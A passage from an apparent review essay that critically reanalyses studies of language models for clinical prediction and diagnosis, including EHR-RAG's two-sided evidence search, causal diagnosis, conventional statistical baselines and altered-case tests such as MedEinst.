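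*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) used this kind of reasoning to work out when doctors should test, treat or do neither. A person's threshold can also reveal how they weigh one harm against another. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

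The invented patient's 17% risk of a long stay is above the 9% threshold, so the right answer is yes, even though a short stay is much more likely. The discharge-planning shortcut lowers the estimate to 7%, which changes the answer to no. If the patient did stay long, this error, introduced by the search for opposing evidence, would turn a correct warning into a miss.

EHR-RAG's prompt requires the judge to answer no when the strength of the evidence on the two sides is roughly balanced. If the evidence cancels out, the patient's risk is the base rate, so answering no is right only if the base rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 9%, that is true of heart attacks in the benchmark's test set (7%), but not of readmissions (12%) or long stays (25%). If "balanced" instead meant a 50% chance of the outcome, the rule would be right only when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

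The prompts make the judge more likely to answer yes for heart attacks and no for readmissions. When the evidence is balanced, this makes sense if missing a heart attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, and missing a readmission is less than about 7 times as harmful as a false alarm. Both assumptions could be reasonable, but Cao and colleagues give no figures for harm. Because the judge is told to return a label rather than a probability, a hospital that weighs these harms differently can't simply apply its own threshold to the output.

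The choice of threshold also affects which model looks better. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model that caught 4 of 7 heart attacks with 5 false alarms had a Macro-F1 of 72.8%. A model that caught 6 with 20 false alarms would score 61.9%. But if each miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the first model's errors do as much harm as 35 false alarms and the second's as much as 30, so the second model is better despite its lower score.

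### Causal counterfactuals need a causal model

Weighing evidence for and against a long stay estimates how likely one is under usual care. It can't show how the stay would change if doctors did something differently. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) describes a diagnostic algorithm built around a causal question of this kind. The algorithm ranks each disease by the expected number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear if a doctor cured that disease alone. Another version counts the symptoms that would remain if the disease were their only possible cause, and gave almost identical results.

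An example with invented numbers shows how the method differs from ordinary probability. Suppose a patient with chest pain has both emphysema and angina, and that emphysema produces such pain in 10% of the patients who have it and angina in 80%, independently of each other. The chance of pain is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.2), or 82%. Curing the angina would remove the pain if the angina had produced it and the emphysema hadn't. Given that the patient has pain, the probability of this is (0.8 × 0.9)/0.82, or 88%. For emphysema the figure is (0.1 × 0.2)/0.82, or 2%. The patient has both diseases, so the probability of having each is 100%, and a doctor can't use it to decide which one to treat for the pain.

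Richens and colleagues compared the causal ranking with a ranking by ordinary probability on 1,671 written cases, using the same disease model for both. The causal method ranked the true disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. It was 2.5% more accurate when only the top-ranked disease counted, but made about 30% fewer errors when more than five diseases were allowed.

They also gave each of 44 doctors at least 50 of the cases. The doctors could list as many possible diseases as they wished, and for each case the algorithms returned a list as long as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if it included the true disease. The doctors averaged 71.40%, the ordinary ranking 72.52% and the causal ranking 77.26%. The causal method matched or beat 33 of the doctors, although they had case notes that the algorithms couldn't use.

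These results depend on a disease model with three layers, for risk factors, diseases and symptoms, connected by numbers that doctors and epidemiologists supplied. The model assumes that any one disease can be enough to produce a symptom, that each disease does so independently of the others, and that no disease ever suppresses a symptom. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, data can't generally establish causal counterfactuals without assumptions of this sort. Their paper cites the asthma and pneumonia example as a reason for causal reasoning, but the model doesn't include the intensive care that explained the asthma pattern. It would need to include treatment to avoid the mistake in that example.

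The test cases were also simulations written by doctors, not hospital records. The researchers preferred them because a diagnosis in a real record may be wrong, but the results don't show how the algorithm would handle the gaps and habits of real record keeping. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, which developed the algorithm. Their paper listed this affiliation but declared no competing interests, a statement they later corrected (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021, *Author Correction*).

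It is unclear whether a language model could supply the missing causal model from what it has learned. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes their causal abilities as a matter of debate. Miller and colleagues found that small networks of the same general type as language models could learn to calculate causal counterfactuals from examples, but they used artificial numerical data. Their mathematical result also assumes that the unobserved factors in a case can be worked out exactly from what happened. This isn't possible with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient stays in hospital for more than a week, because many combinations of unobserved factors could lead to the same outcome.

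## Benchmark comparisons on past patient records

Researchers run several methods on the same past records and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. They do this to find out how often models neglect one side of a record and how much a search for opposing evidence helps in practice, since Bayes' rule can't show either.

### EHR-RAG's scores

Cao and colleagues tested EHR-RAG against five simpler methods on four EHRSHOT tasks. All six used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 in the main comparison. One simpler method truncates the record to the latest 1,000 events, and another keeps the 1,000 events with the most frequent codes. The other three are ordinary retrieval of ten chunks of the record, random selection of chunks, and a method that lets the model write its own searches over three rounds. For each task, the table compares EHR-RAG with the simpler method that had the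 highest Macro-F1.

| Task | Best simpler method | Its Macro-F1 | EHR-RAG's Macro-F1 | Its accuracy | EHR-RAG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Latest 1,000 events | 66.52% | 70.15% | 69.41% | 74.12% |
| Readmission within 30 days | Random chunks | 49.63% | 60.91% | 52.67% | 71.76% |
| Heart attack within a year | Ordinary retrieval | 59.83% | 76.29% | 90.04% | 92.95% |
| Anemia | Random chunks | 32.39% | 44.07% | 48.42% | 57.01% |

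EHR-RAG scored highest on both measures for every task, and its Macro-F1 was 10.76 points higher on average. But the methods it was compared with were weak. On readmission and anemia, the best of the simpler methods used randomly selected evidence and outperformed those with more deliberate selection.

EHR-RAG's accuracy is also modest in absolute terms. Always predicting a short stay would probably have been right slightly more often, about 75% of the time. That approach would have a much lower Macro-F1, but a score of 70% still leaves many errors. For severe anemia, the grade that matters most, EHR-RAG's F1 was 9.38%.

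### Which answers changed

Cao and colleagues don't state how many cases they tested, but their accuracies fit test sets of 255, 262, 241 and 442 cases. For example, 74.12% is 189 out of 255. If this inference is right, they used only 11% to 12% of the benchmark's test labels for the three yes-or-no tasks.

The set sizes also make it possible to work out which kinds of answer improved. On a yes-or-no task, false alarms and misses together make up all the errors, so the formula for F1 can be turned around to give the number of hits:

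hits = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

In predicting readmission, EHR-RAG made 74 errors and had an F1 of 40.32% on readmitted patients, so it correctly flagged 25 of them. The other counts below come from the same calculation, except those for the version without the dual-path component, which come from its accuracy and Macro-F1.

| Task | Method | Correct "yes" | Correct "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Latest 1,000 events | 51 | 126 |
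| Long stay | EHR-RAG without the dual path | 51 | 129 |
| Long stay | EHR-RAG | 48 | 141 |
| Readmission | Random chunks | 34 | 104 |
| Readmission | EHR-RAG | 25 | 163 |
| Heart attack | Ordinary retrieval | 4 | 213 |
| Heart attack | EHR-RAG | 11 | 213 |

On readmission, EHR-RAG correctly flagged nine fewer readmitted patients than the random method and raised 59 fewer false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a missed readmission is less than about 6.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. But it may not mean that EHR-RAG was better at distinguishing patients who were readmitted from those who were not.

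Balanced accuracy averages the share of patients with the outcome whom a method flags and the share of patients without it whom the method clears, so a method can't gain much just by answering yes less often. The published scores imply that at least 35 of the 262 patients were readmitted. If the number was exactly 35, balanced accuracy was 71.5% for random chunks and 71.6% for EHR-RAG. The 11-point gain in Macro-F1 would then come almost entirely from answering yes less often, which is what the judge's instructions for this task require.

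The heart attack result is more impressive. EHR-RAG caught 11 patients instead of 4, with no more false alarms than ordinary retrieval. The instructions for that task favor answering yes, which would normally increase both hits and false alarms, so EHR-RAG seems to have separated the patients better. However, this gain, the largest in the comparison, comes from seven patients.

### Removing the dual path

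EHR-RAG also searches differently from the other methods, so these comparisons don't show how much arguing both sides contributed. Cao and colleagues therefore ran an ablation on two of the tasks, removing one component at a time.

| Component removed | Long stay: Macro-F1 (accuracy) | Anemia: Macro-F1 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate handling of numbers, and weighting by time | −1.68 (−1.18) | −3.95 (−3.62) |
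| Repeated searching | −1.96 (−1.96) | −2.63 (−2.94) |
| Dual path | −2.60 (−3.53) | −5.49 (−10.18) |

Removing the dual path reduced performance most on both tasks. For long stays, however, the 3.53-point loss in accuracy amounts to only nine predictions out of 255. Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and GPT-5's answers could vary between runs. A difference of nine would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the versions with and without the dual path disagreed on at most 17 of the 255 cases. If they disagreed on 29, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

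Adding the dual path gave 12 more correct predictions of a short stay and 3 fewer of a long one. If a quarter of the patients had long stays, balanced accuracy rose by less than one point, from 73.6% to 74.4%. The judge's default to no would shift predictions toward short stays whether or not the opposing argument was any good.

For anemia, the loss is about 45 predictions out of 442, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its cause is unclear because removing the dual path takes away a search, two written arguments and, presumably, the judge's special prompt. The anemia prompt includes an instruction to prefer the middle grades when uncertain, and those are the two grades on which EHR-RAG gained most over the simpler methods. A more informative ablation would remove only the argument for the negative outcome, keeping the judge's instructions and the amount of evidence the same.

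The other methods may also have received the extra instructions. The paper's appendix describes a "unified prompt framework" that supplies the task details to the models, but the prompt printed for those methods has no place for the instructions. EHR-RAG's advantage was smallest on long stay, the only task without an extra instruction, though with four tasks this could easily be a coincidence. Cao and colleagues could find out whether the instructions contributed to the advantage by running the simpler methods with the judge's wording.

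They did not run the ablation on readmission or heart attacks, the tasks where the extra instructions push hardest toward one answer.

Their claim that the gains hold across language models has a more basic problem. They repeated the long-stay comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a large commercial model from November 2025, and with the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B. The published results for the two are identical: all 24 numbers match to the second decimal place. Two such different models could hardly have produced this, so someone probably copied one set of results over the other. The comparison therefore supports a gain on two models at most. In the duplicated results, EHR-RAG's accuracy is 56.08%, well below what always predicting a short stay would probably achieve. (The paper's introduction also gives the anemia gain as 7.66 points rather than 11.68. The smaller figure is the gain for patients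 with normal blood.)

Cao and colleagues also didn't test the claim about spurious correlations. They didn't alter any cases to see whether the predictions changed, and all the records came from Stanford, so a model that exploited a habit of Stanford's staff would have scored better. They didn't measure calibration or the effect on clinicians either. The benchmark supports only narrower conclusions, that the whole system beat several weak alternatives on a few hundred cases per task and that the dual path was probably useful for anemia.

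### Checking a diagnosis backward

*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Dual-Inf, another system that makes a model test its first answer. It reasons from symptoms to diseases and then back again. The model first reads a short case and lists possible diagnoses with reasons. A second step takes only the diagnoses and recalls the symptoms and test results each usually produces. A third step compares the two, discards reasons that conflict with the recalled knowledge, and adds any that the first step missed. If a diagnosis has fewer than three supporting reasons, the model tries again, for up to five rounds.

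The backward step produces a list of expected findings, as deliberate reflection does and EHR-RAG does not. But the rule for rejecting a diagnosis counts only the reasons in favor of it. Three overlapping signs of the same problem would be enough to keep a diagnosis, even if there were a strong finding against it.

With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533 for diagnostic accuracy. The best alternative, which generated five answers and kept the most consistent diagnoses, scored 0.472. The improvement was similar with GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 70B. The explanations improved more, from 0.334 to 0.446 for agreement with reasons written by physicians, although GPT-4o did the scoring. In a manual check of 100 faulty outputs, factual errors fell from 17 to about 8, but 76 still left out at least two pieces of evidence.

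All of these models predate GPT-5, and the cases were very different from hospital records. Zhou and colleagues used 570 notes from medical exercises, averaging 114 words each. The writer of an exercise has already picked out the facts that matter, which removes the problem that EHR-RAG's searches are meant to solve.

Language models may also be able to score well on exercises with less weighing of evidence than the scores suggest. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple counting method on 719 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o picked out the main findings in each question, and a program counted how often each possible diagnosis appeared near those findings in a large collection of text. The program then combined the counts using Bayes' rule, treating the findings as independent. This method got 46.7% of the questions right, compared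 with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small language model trained on the same text. With a different collection, the method scored 44.5% and LLaMA 65B scored 47.0%. Both models are weak by current standards, but if word counts can score about as well as a language model on a test, the model's score is poor evidence that it reasons like a doctor.

### Editing the case

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses altered cases as part of the diagnosis. Yue Guo co-wrote both this paper and the one on EHR-RAG. The model proposes three diagnoses and then takes the roles of up to five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a neurologist. Each specialist picks out the findings that support a diagnosis and rewrites the case without them, or with milder, more severe or different findings. The specialists discuss the results over several rounds.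 If fewer than three quarters agree at the end, a judge decides.

To measure how much a finding matters, You and colleagues define the counterfactual probability gap:

gap = |P(d given the original case) − P(d′ given the edited case)|

Here d is the model's diagnosis for the original case, and d′ is its diagnosis after the edit. If deleting a cough lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.5 and the model still answers pneumonia, the gap is 0.4. In the specialists' instructions, a gap above 0.2 is critical and one below 0.1 is "not discriminating".

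This definition has a serious flaw, because d and d′ can be different diseases. Suppose the model assigns pneumonia a probability of 90% before the edit and heart failure a probability of 90% afterward. The edit has changed the diagnosis, yet the gap is zero. A separate term for the change of diagnosis helps the system choose which edits to show the specialists, but the gap they read is still misleading.

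This seems to have happened in the paper's example, a man with fluid in his lungs after a brain hemorrhage. Removing the findings that supported one lung disease changed the diagnosis to a heart condition. But the gap was small, so a specialist concluded that the findings didn't help distinguish the diagnoses. Measuring the probability of the original diagnosis in both versions of the case would fix the problem.

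You et al. tested seven language models on emergency-room cases and published case reports. Their system had the highest average accuracy with every model. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | Best alternative | Case editing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 62.1% |

The gains are consistent, which is some reason to take them seriously. But the test sets had 80 to 100 cases each, and only about 50 for the two larger models. The difference from the best alternative was not statistically significant for any of the seven models.

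The evidence that editing produced the gains comes from an ablation on 30 case reports with LLaMA 3.1 8B. When the researchers removed the editing step, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six cases. Those 30 cases also seem unrepresentative. In the main comparison, the complete system with the same model scored 22.7% on 100 case reports, about the same as it scored on the 30 without editing.

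The edits were also less informative for a stronger model. When the diagnosis stayed the same after an edit, confidence in it fell in 85.3% of case reports for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 50.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Confidence should fall if the edit removed important support. The way the probabilities were obtained may partly explain the difference. LLaMA's came from the model's internal scores for each word, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had to state a number whenever such scores were unavailable.

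Two physicians also compared 12 pairs of written explanations without knowing which method had produced each one. They trusted the new system's explanation more in 66.7% of judgments and the one from ordinary step-by-step reasoning more in 16.7%. But both physicians were authors of the paper, and they agreed on only half of the pairs.

### When the patient looks well but the blood pressure is low

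Arguing both sides should be most useful when the evidence conflicts. In *CARE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from intensive-care records with conflicting signs. They selected hours when a patient reported no pain and was calm or lightly sedated, but had spent more than five minutes with dangerously low blood pressure. The task was to predict whether the patient's organ function would get substantially worse within 12 hours. Half of the 1,000 test cases were positive, and guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

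Their system, also called CARE, splits the work so that patient data never leave the hospital. GPT-5 writes a five-step scale, from very likely stable to very likely worsening, without seeing any patient. A simple program places the patient on the scale, and a model running inside the hospital requests further measurements, such as lactate or urine output. GPT-5 then receives the patient's step and the types of measurement available, but not their values, and suggests which steps to consider. The hospital's system updates the patient's position using the real values and makes the prediction. These stages are meant to stop the model from settling on an answer before weighing the conflicting signs, although CARE does not assign an advocate to each outcome.

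The results were poor. CARE's balanced accuracy was 54.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the local model, and 50.4% and 49.5% with two other local models. Single answers from the three local models scored between 49.0% and 51.6%, often because a model heavily favored one answer. For example, LLaDA2.1-Flash flagged 94% of the patients who got worse but also 93% of those who didn't.

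The best version of CARE was the only method to get more than half of both groups right, as Liu and colleagues emphasize, but it would not make a useful alarm. In the pool from which they drew the test cases, 8.7% of patients got worse. At CARE's rates of hits and false alarms, about 10% of its warnings in that pool would be correct, so a warning would hardly change a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk.

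The staged reasoning also added little. A version that only gathered measurements and made a decision scored 54.1%, half a percentage point below the full system. Conflict may not have been the main difficulty. In a smaller test of 200 cases where the patient's appearance and blood pressure were both concerning, single answers from the three models still scored between 49.0% and 51.5%.

### Extra computation

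EHR-RAG, Dual-Inf and case editing all call the model many more times per case than the simpler methods do. EHR-RAG's design requires at least six calls per prediction, while ordinary retrieval needs one. Extra calls can raise accuracy even if none of them introduces an opposing argument. Suppose a model gets a case right 60% of the time and its errors are independent across attempts. The majority answer from five attempts would then be right 68% of the time.

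A fair test would therefore let the simpler method use the same amount of computation, for example by answering repeatedly and taking a vote. Cao and colleagues limited how much text the model could read at once, with the same limit for every method, but didn't test voting. Zhou and colleagues compared Dual-Inf with a method that generated five answers, but Dual-Inf has three steps and can repeat them up to five times. In the study by You and colleagues, the simpler method generated only three answers, while the method it was compared with had several specialists edit cases and talk over several rounds.

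Liu and colleagues report the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each method used, which shows the imbalance. They had the same three local models either vote or debate. In one form of debate, each model revised its answer after reading the others' latest replies. In the other, the models responded in turn, and the most confident answer became the final one.

| Method | Tokens per case | Balanced accuracy |
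|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2,740 | 49.4% |
| Debate with simultaneous replies | 12,912 | 50.9% |
| Debate in turn, most confident answer wins | 20,458 | 49.9% |

Debate used roughly five to seven times the resources of voting and brought no clear benefit. But every method here did about as well as guessing, so the result is weak evidence about how debate would perform on tasks where the models have useful information to exchange. The debaters also argued for their own answers, whereas EHR-RAG assigns each advocate a side.

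So none of these four studies can separate the benefit of considering the opposite from the benefit of extra computation. If a vote among five ordinary answers works as well, a hospital would find it easier to build, and the share of votes would give at least a rough indication of how uncertain the model is.

### Ordinary statistical models

A hospital could also use a conventional model instead of a language model. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models with six conventional ones on seven outcomes, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The conventional models included logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, and random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. Wang and colleagues trained the conventional models on 6,600 patients and kept the default settings.

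The table below shows the AUROC of the best model of each type on the older of the study's two sets of records. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |
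| More than one intensive-care stay | 0.756 | 0.619 |
| Sepsis | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.833 | 0.741 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Early admission to intensive care | 0.734 | 0.646 |

The conventional models beat the language models on all seven outcomes, except that one of Google's Gemini models narrowly won on early intensive care by a different measure. On readmission, most of the language models did slightly worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues also tried better prompts on six of the language models, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and asking a model to reflect on its answer. Some of these helped, especially worked examples, but none made a language model outperform the conventional models.

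The same happened on Liu and colleagues' intensive-care cases. A random forest and XGBoost, trained on only 400 labeled cases, reached balanced accuracies of 60.7% and 59.6%, compared with 54.6% for the best version of CARE.

These comparisons favor the conventional models in one respect, because those models were trained on data from patients at the same hospital and the language models mostly were not. Part of the conventional models' lead could come from shortcuts specific to that hospital. Language models don't need training data for each outcome, but hospitals have plenty of data on deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay, so a conventional model is a realistic alternative for predicting these.

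Cao and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared EHR-RAG with two versions of logistic regression, one using counts of events in the record and the other using a summary from a model pretrained on health records. EHR-RAG did better in most comparisons where the regressions had only a few training examples. They report that it matched or beat the regressions even when the regressions had all the training data.

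The choice of metric may explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Logistic regression gives a probability, so researchers must choose a cutoff above which it counts as a positive prediction. When only 7% of patients have a heart attack, few will have a predicted risk above 50%, so at that cutoff even a model that ranks patients well would flag few patients and have a low Macro-F1. Cao and colleagues don't say what cutoff they used. AUROC would avoid this problem, but it needs a risk score for each patient, and EHR-RAG's judge returns only a label.

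Newer language models could produce different results. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4, and the most recent models in any of these studies date from early 2026. But progress on other tasks may not carry over to clinical prediction. On readmission, Claude 4 scored 0.450, lower than the older GPT-4o, which scored 0.478.

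## Tests with altered patient cases

An altered case can expose a shortcut that a score on past records can't, because the shortcut holds in those records. To find out whether a model relies on the hour of a blood test, a tester copies the record, changes the test time from 4 am to 4 pm, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If the answer changes more often than it does when the same record is run twice, the model is using the hour.

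Testers need both irrelevant edits, such as the gender swaps by Sakib and colleagues, and decisive edits, which replace the finding that settles the diagnosis. A model that ignored the whole record would pass every test with irrelevant edits, and one that changed its answer after even a minor edit would do well on many tests with decisive edits.

Cao and colleagues ran neither kind of test on EHR-RAG, so evidence on whether two-sided reasoning weakens shortcuts has to come from other systems.

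### Swapping the decisive finding

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, whose relatives have had collapsed lungs. The two versions differ only in one detail of his medical history. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lung.

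The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients. Chen and colleagues kept only those for which the dataset's probabilities for the right diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%. A language model then found the phrase that most favored the right diagnosis over the rival, chose a comparable finding from the dataset's list for the rival, and rewrote the sentence. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results, and each pair of original and rewritten cases was kept if at least two of the three models accepted the new diagnosis.

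Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs for plausibility, logic, minimal editing and similar qualities, and passed 96.1%. If the unchecked pairs are about as good, roughly 150 of them are flawed, far too few to explain the results below.

The main measure is the bias trap rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the altered case the same diagnosis as the original. It includes only pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly.

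| Model | Originals solved | Both cases solved | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30% | 15.78% | 51.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58% | 10.97% | 60.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09% | 12.36% | 42.98% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 6.51% | 1.19% | 44.00% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to overlook contrary evidence. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 has a high trap rate, but it also solved both cases in a pair more often than any other model tested on its own. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model, has nearly the same trap rate as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it rarely solved the original case, so its rate is based on very few pairs.

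Some features of the test probably raise the trap rate. The judges had to decide whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, not whether it was more likely than the old one. A doctor might well think first of a collapsed lung in a young smoker with that family history, and would order a scan before settling on either answer. Chen and colleagues didn't ask physicians to diagnose the pairs, so there is no human trap rate for comparison. Since the originals were close calls, counting only those a model solved tends to select pairs where its general leaning matched the original answer. Even so, a model that used the decisive finding should not repeat the old diagnosis half the time.

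GPT-5 also sorted its own errors by how the written reasoning treated the decisive finding. The reasoning never mentioned the finding in over 35% of the errors, mentioned it without analyzing it enough in about 43%, and explained it away in about 22%. A search for opposing evidence could plausibly help with the first group, but it would do less for the last, where the model already had the evidence and dismissed it.

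### A system that penalizes missing evidence

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, which comes closest to testing two-sided reasoning against shortcuts. It runs on Qwen3-32B, an open model. To separate first impressions from facts, it first lists five candidate diagnoses in one step and, in another, summarizes the case without reference to any diagnosis, marking each finding as present, explicitly absent or not mentioned.

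The system next searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and links these to the patient's findings as matches or conflicts. Then it works backward. For each candidate it asks what the patient should have if the diagnosis were right, and rereads the case for anything that seems to be missing. An expected finding that still doesn't turn up counts against the diagnosis. The score for a diagnosis d is:

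S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × expected findings not found

The w's are weights that the designers set. If all three were 1, a disease with four matches, one conflict and two missing findings would score 1, and a disease with three matches and one missing finding would score 2. The model makes the final choice after reading these scores, its first impression and similar cases from memory.

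The penalty addresses a limitation of EHR-RAG, whose search can only return lines that are in the record. But the penalty treats a finding that nobody looked for much like one that a doctor checked and ruled out. A disease with a long textbook description can also be penalized simply because the case is short.

Both problems appear in the system's reasoning about the 22-year-old. It correctly changed its answer from a collapsed lung to pulmonary embolism, but a doctor checking its reasons would have found three errors. It cited the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung, although the case mentioned no scans at all and diagnosing pulmonary embolism also requires one. It wrongly treated the old vein clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. It also said the patient had previously had a collapsed lung, although the edit had removed that detail.

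Absent findings seem to be a general weak point. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested five small open models on different combinations of findings from the same case and measured how each combination changed the model's preference among diagnoses. Medical reviewers then examined 130 strong effects from DDXPlus cases and judged 11 invalid. All 11 were among the 20 that an automatic check had flagged for misuse of absent findings. For example, the absence of recent travel abroad raised support for an asthma attack. Liao and colleagues deliberately sampled suspicious effects, so 11 in 130 isn't an error rate. But asking a model to reason about absent findings is useful only if the model can identify which ones are relevant.

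### Fewer traps or more solved cases?

The plain model's trap rate was 43.46%. ECR-Agent reduced it to 38.32% with structured reasoning, and to 33.75% when the system also had a memory built from labeled cases. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that checking evidence solves the problem. Multiplying each trap rate by the share of original cases solved leads to a different conclusion.

| Share of all 5,383 pairs | Qwen3-32B alone | With structured reasoning | With memory as well |
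|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 40.3% | 55.5% | 69.5% |
| Altered case also solved | 11.9% | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| Old diagnosis repeated (trapped) | 17.5% | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Other wrong answer on the altered case | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.8% |

The number of traps rose at each stage because the system solved more original cases, and a pair can count as a trap only if the system solved its original. The trap rate fell because the number of solved originals rose faster than the number of traps.

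A doctor can use the rate to judge how likely a system is to persist with a diagnosis that was right before the decisive fact changed, while a hospital can use the share to see how often the whole test produced that error. Neither shows whether the full system escaped traps that had caught the plain model. Even if it solved every original that the plain model had solved and fell into all the same traps, a trap rate of about 20% among the newly solved pairs would bring the overall rate down to 33.75%. Comparing the versions only on pairs whose originals they all solved would show whether it escaped any, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

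A lower share of trapped pairs can also be misleading. MDAgents, a system in which copies of a model take different medical roles and discuss the case, was trapped in 12.0% of pairs when running on Qwen3-32B. But it solved only 29.7% of the original cases, and it got both cases right in 10.3% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for the plain model. The fairest single figure is therefore the share of pairs with both cases right. By that measure, ECR-Agent doubled the plain model's score, but it still got at least one case wrong in three pairs out of four.

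Adding memory did less for robustness than the trap rate suggests. Before structured reasoning was added, the system solved the altered version of 29% of the original cases it had solved. Structured reasoning raised this share to 36%, and adding memory lowered it slightly, to 35%. The trap rate still fell with memory because more of the wrong answers named a third disease. The metric doesn't count those errors as traps, but the patients would still have had the wrong diagnosis.

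These results can't show which part of the system helped. Structured reasoning added the neutral summary, the database searches, the backward check and many more calls to the model together, and no ablation removes only the penalty for missing findings. The memory came from 853 labeled cases, on which GPT-5 corrected the system's reasoning for up to three rounds. Those cases came from the same artificial patient generator as the test, so the system, unlike the models it was compared with, could learn from them how that generator defines each disease.

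### Searching for what the edit changed

Retrieval can also fail on altered cases, because a search that ranks text by closeness in meaning can return the same passages for two nearly identical cases. In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) report a typical similarity of about 0.94 between paired cases, where 1 means identical. To address this, they list the patient's findings and check whether the retrieved passages cover each one. For any finding not covered, they search again with a question about how it changes the management of the condition.

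MamaBench contains 217 pairs of original and altered cases about mothers and children, which a three-member medical team wrote in the patient's or parent's own words. Its trap rate counts any wrong answer on the altered case, not only a repeat of the old diagnosis, so it isn't comparable with MedEinst's. By this stricter count, GPT-5's trap rate on MedEinst would be 71%. On MamaBench, the newer GPT-5.4 had a trap rate of 25.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of 25.8%. Better models and clearer cases may each explain some of the difference.

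With GPT-4o, adding the full method to an ordinary search reduced the trap rate from 39.4% to 35.9%, but the number of failed pairs fell only from 61 to 60. Almost all of the reduction came from solving more originals, as with ECR-Agent. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence because the model solved about the same number of originals with and without the method (177 and 178), while failures on the altered cases fell from 46 to 36.

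That is a gain of ten pairs, but the method also included new instructions, such as to analyze every finding and check that the diagnosis explains them all. Adewuyi and colleagues wrote them after studying 113 earlier failures. If those failures came from the same 217 pairs, the instructions were partly fitted to the test. In the GPT-4o ablation, the instructions alone accounted for seven of the 13 additional pairs in which both cases were right, and the extra searches accounted for the other six. So a search aimed at neglected findings probably helps a little, and at best the same is true of EHR-RAG's second search.

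### Can models name the fact that would change the answer?

An advocate for the opposite outcome needs to know what would support that outcome. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) tested a similar ability in six models, using 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. After answering a question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified other option correct, and then answer the changed question.

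Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In one valid attempt, MedGemma 27B raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In an invalid one, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer. Of the 672 invalid attempts, 385 failed in this way, and 175 altered more of the case than necessary. Most of the rest restated the desired answer without changing the facts.

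MedGemma, a medical model from Google, produced 95 of the valid changes. The other five models produced 133 in 750 attempts, or 18%. Answering the original question correctly did not guarantee a valid change. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but made valid changes in only 10%.

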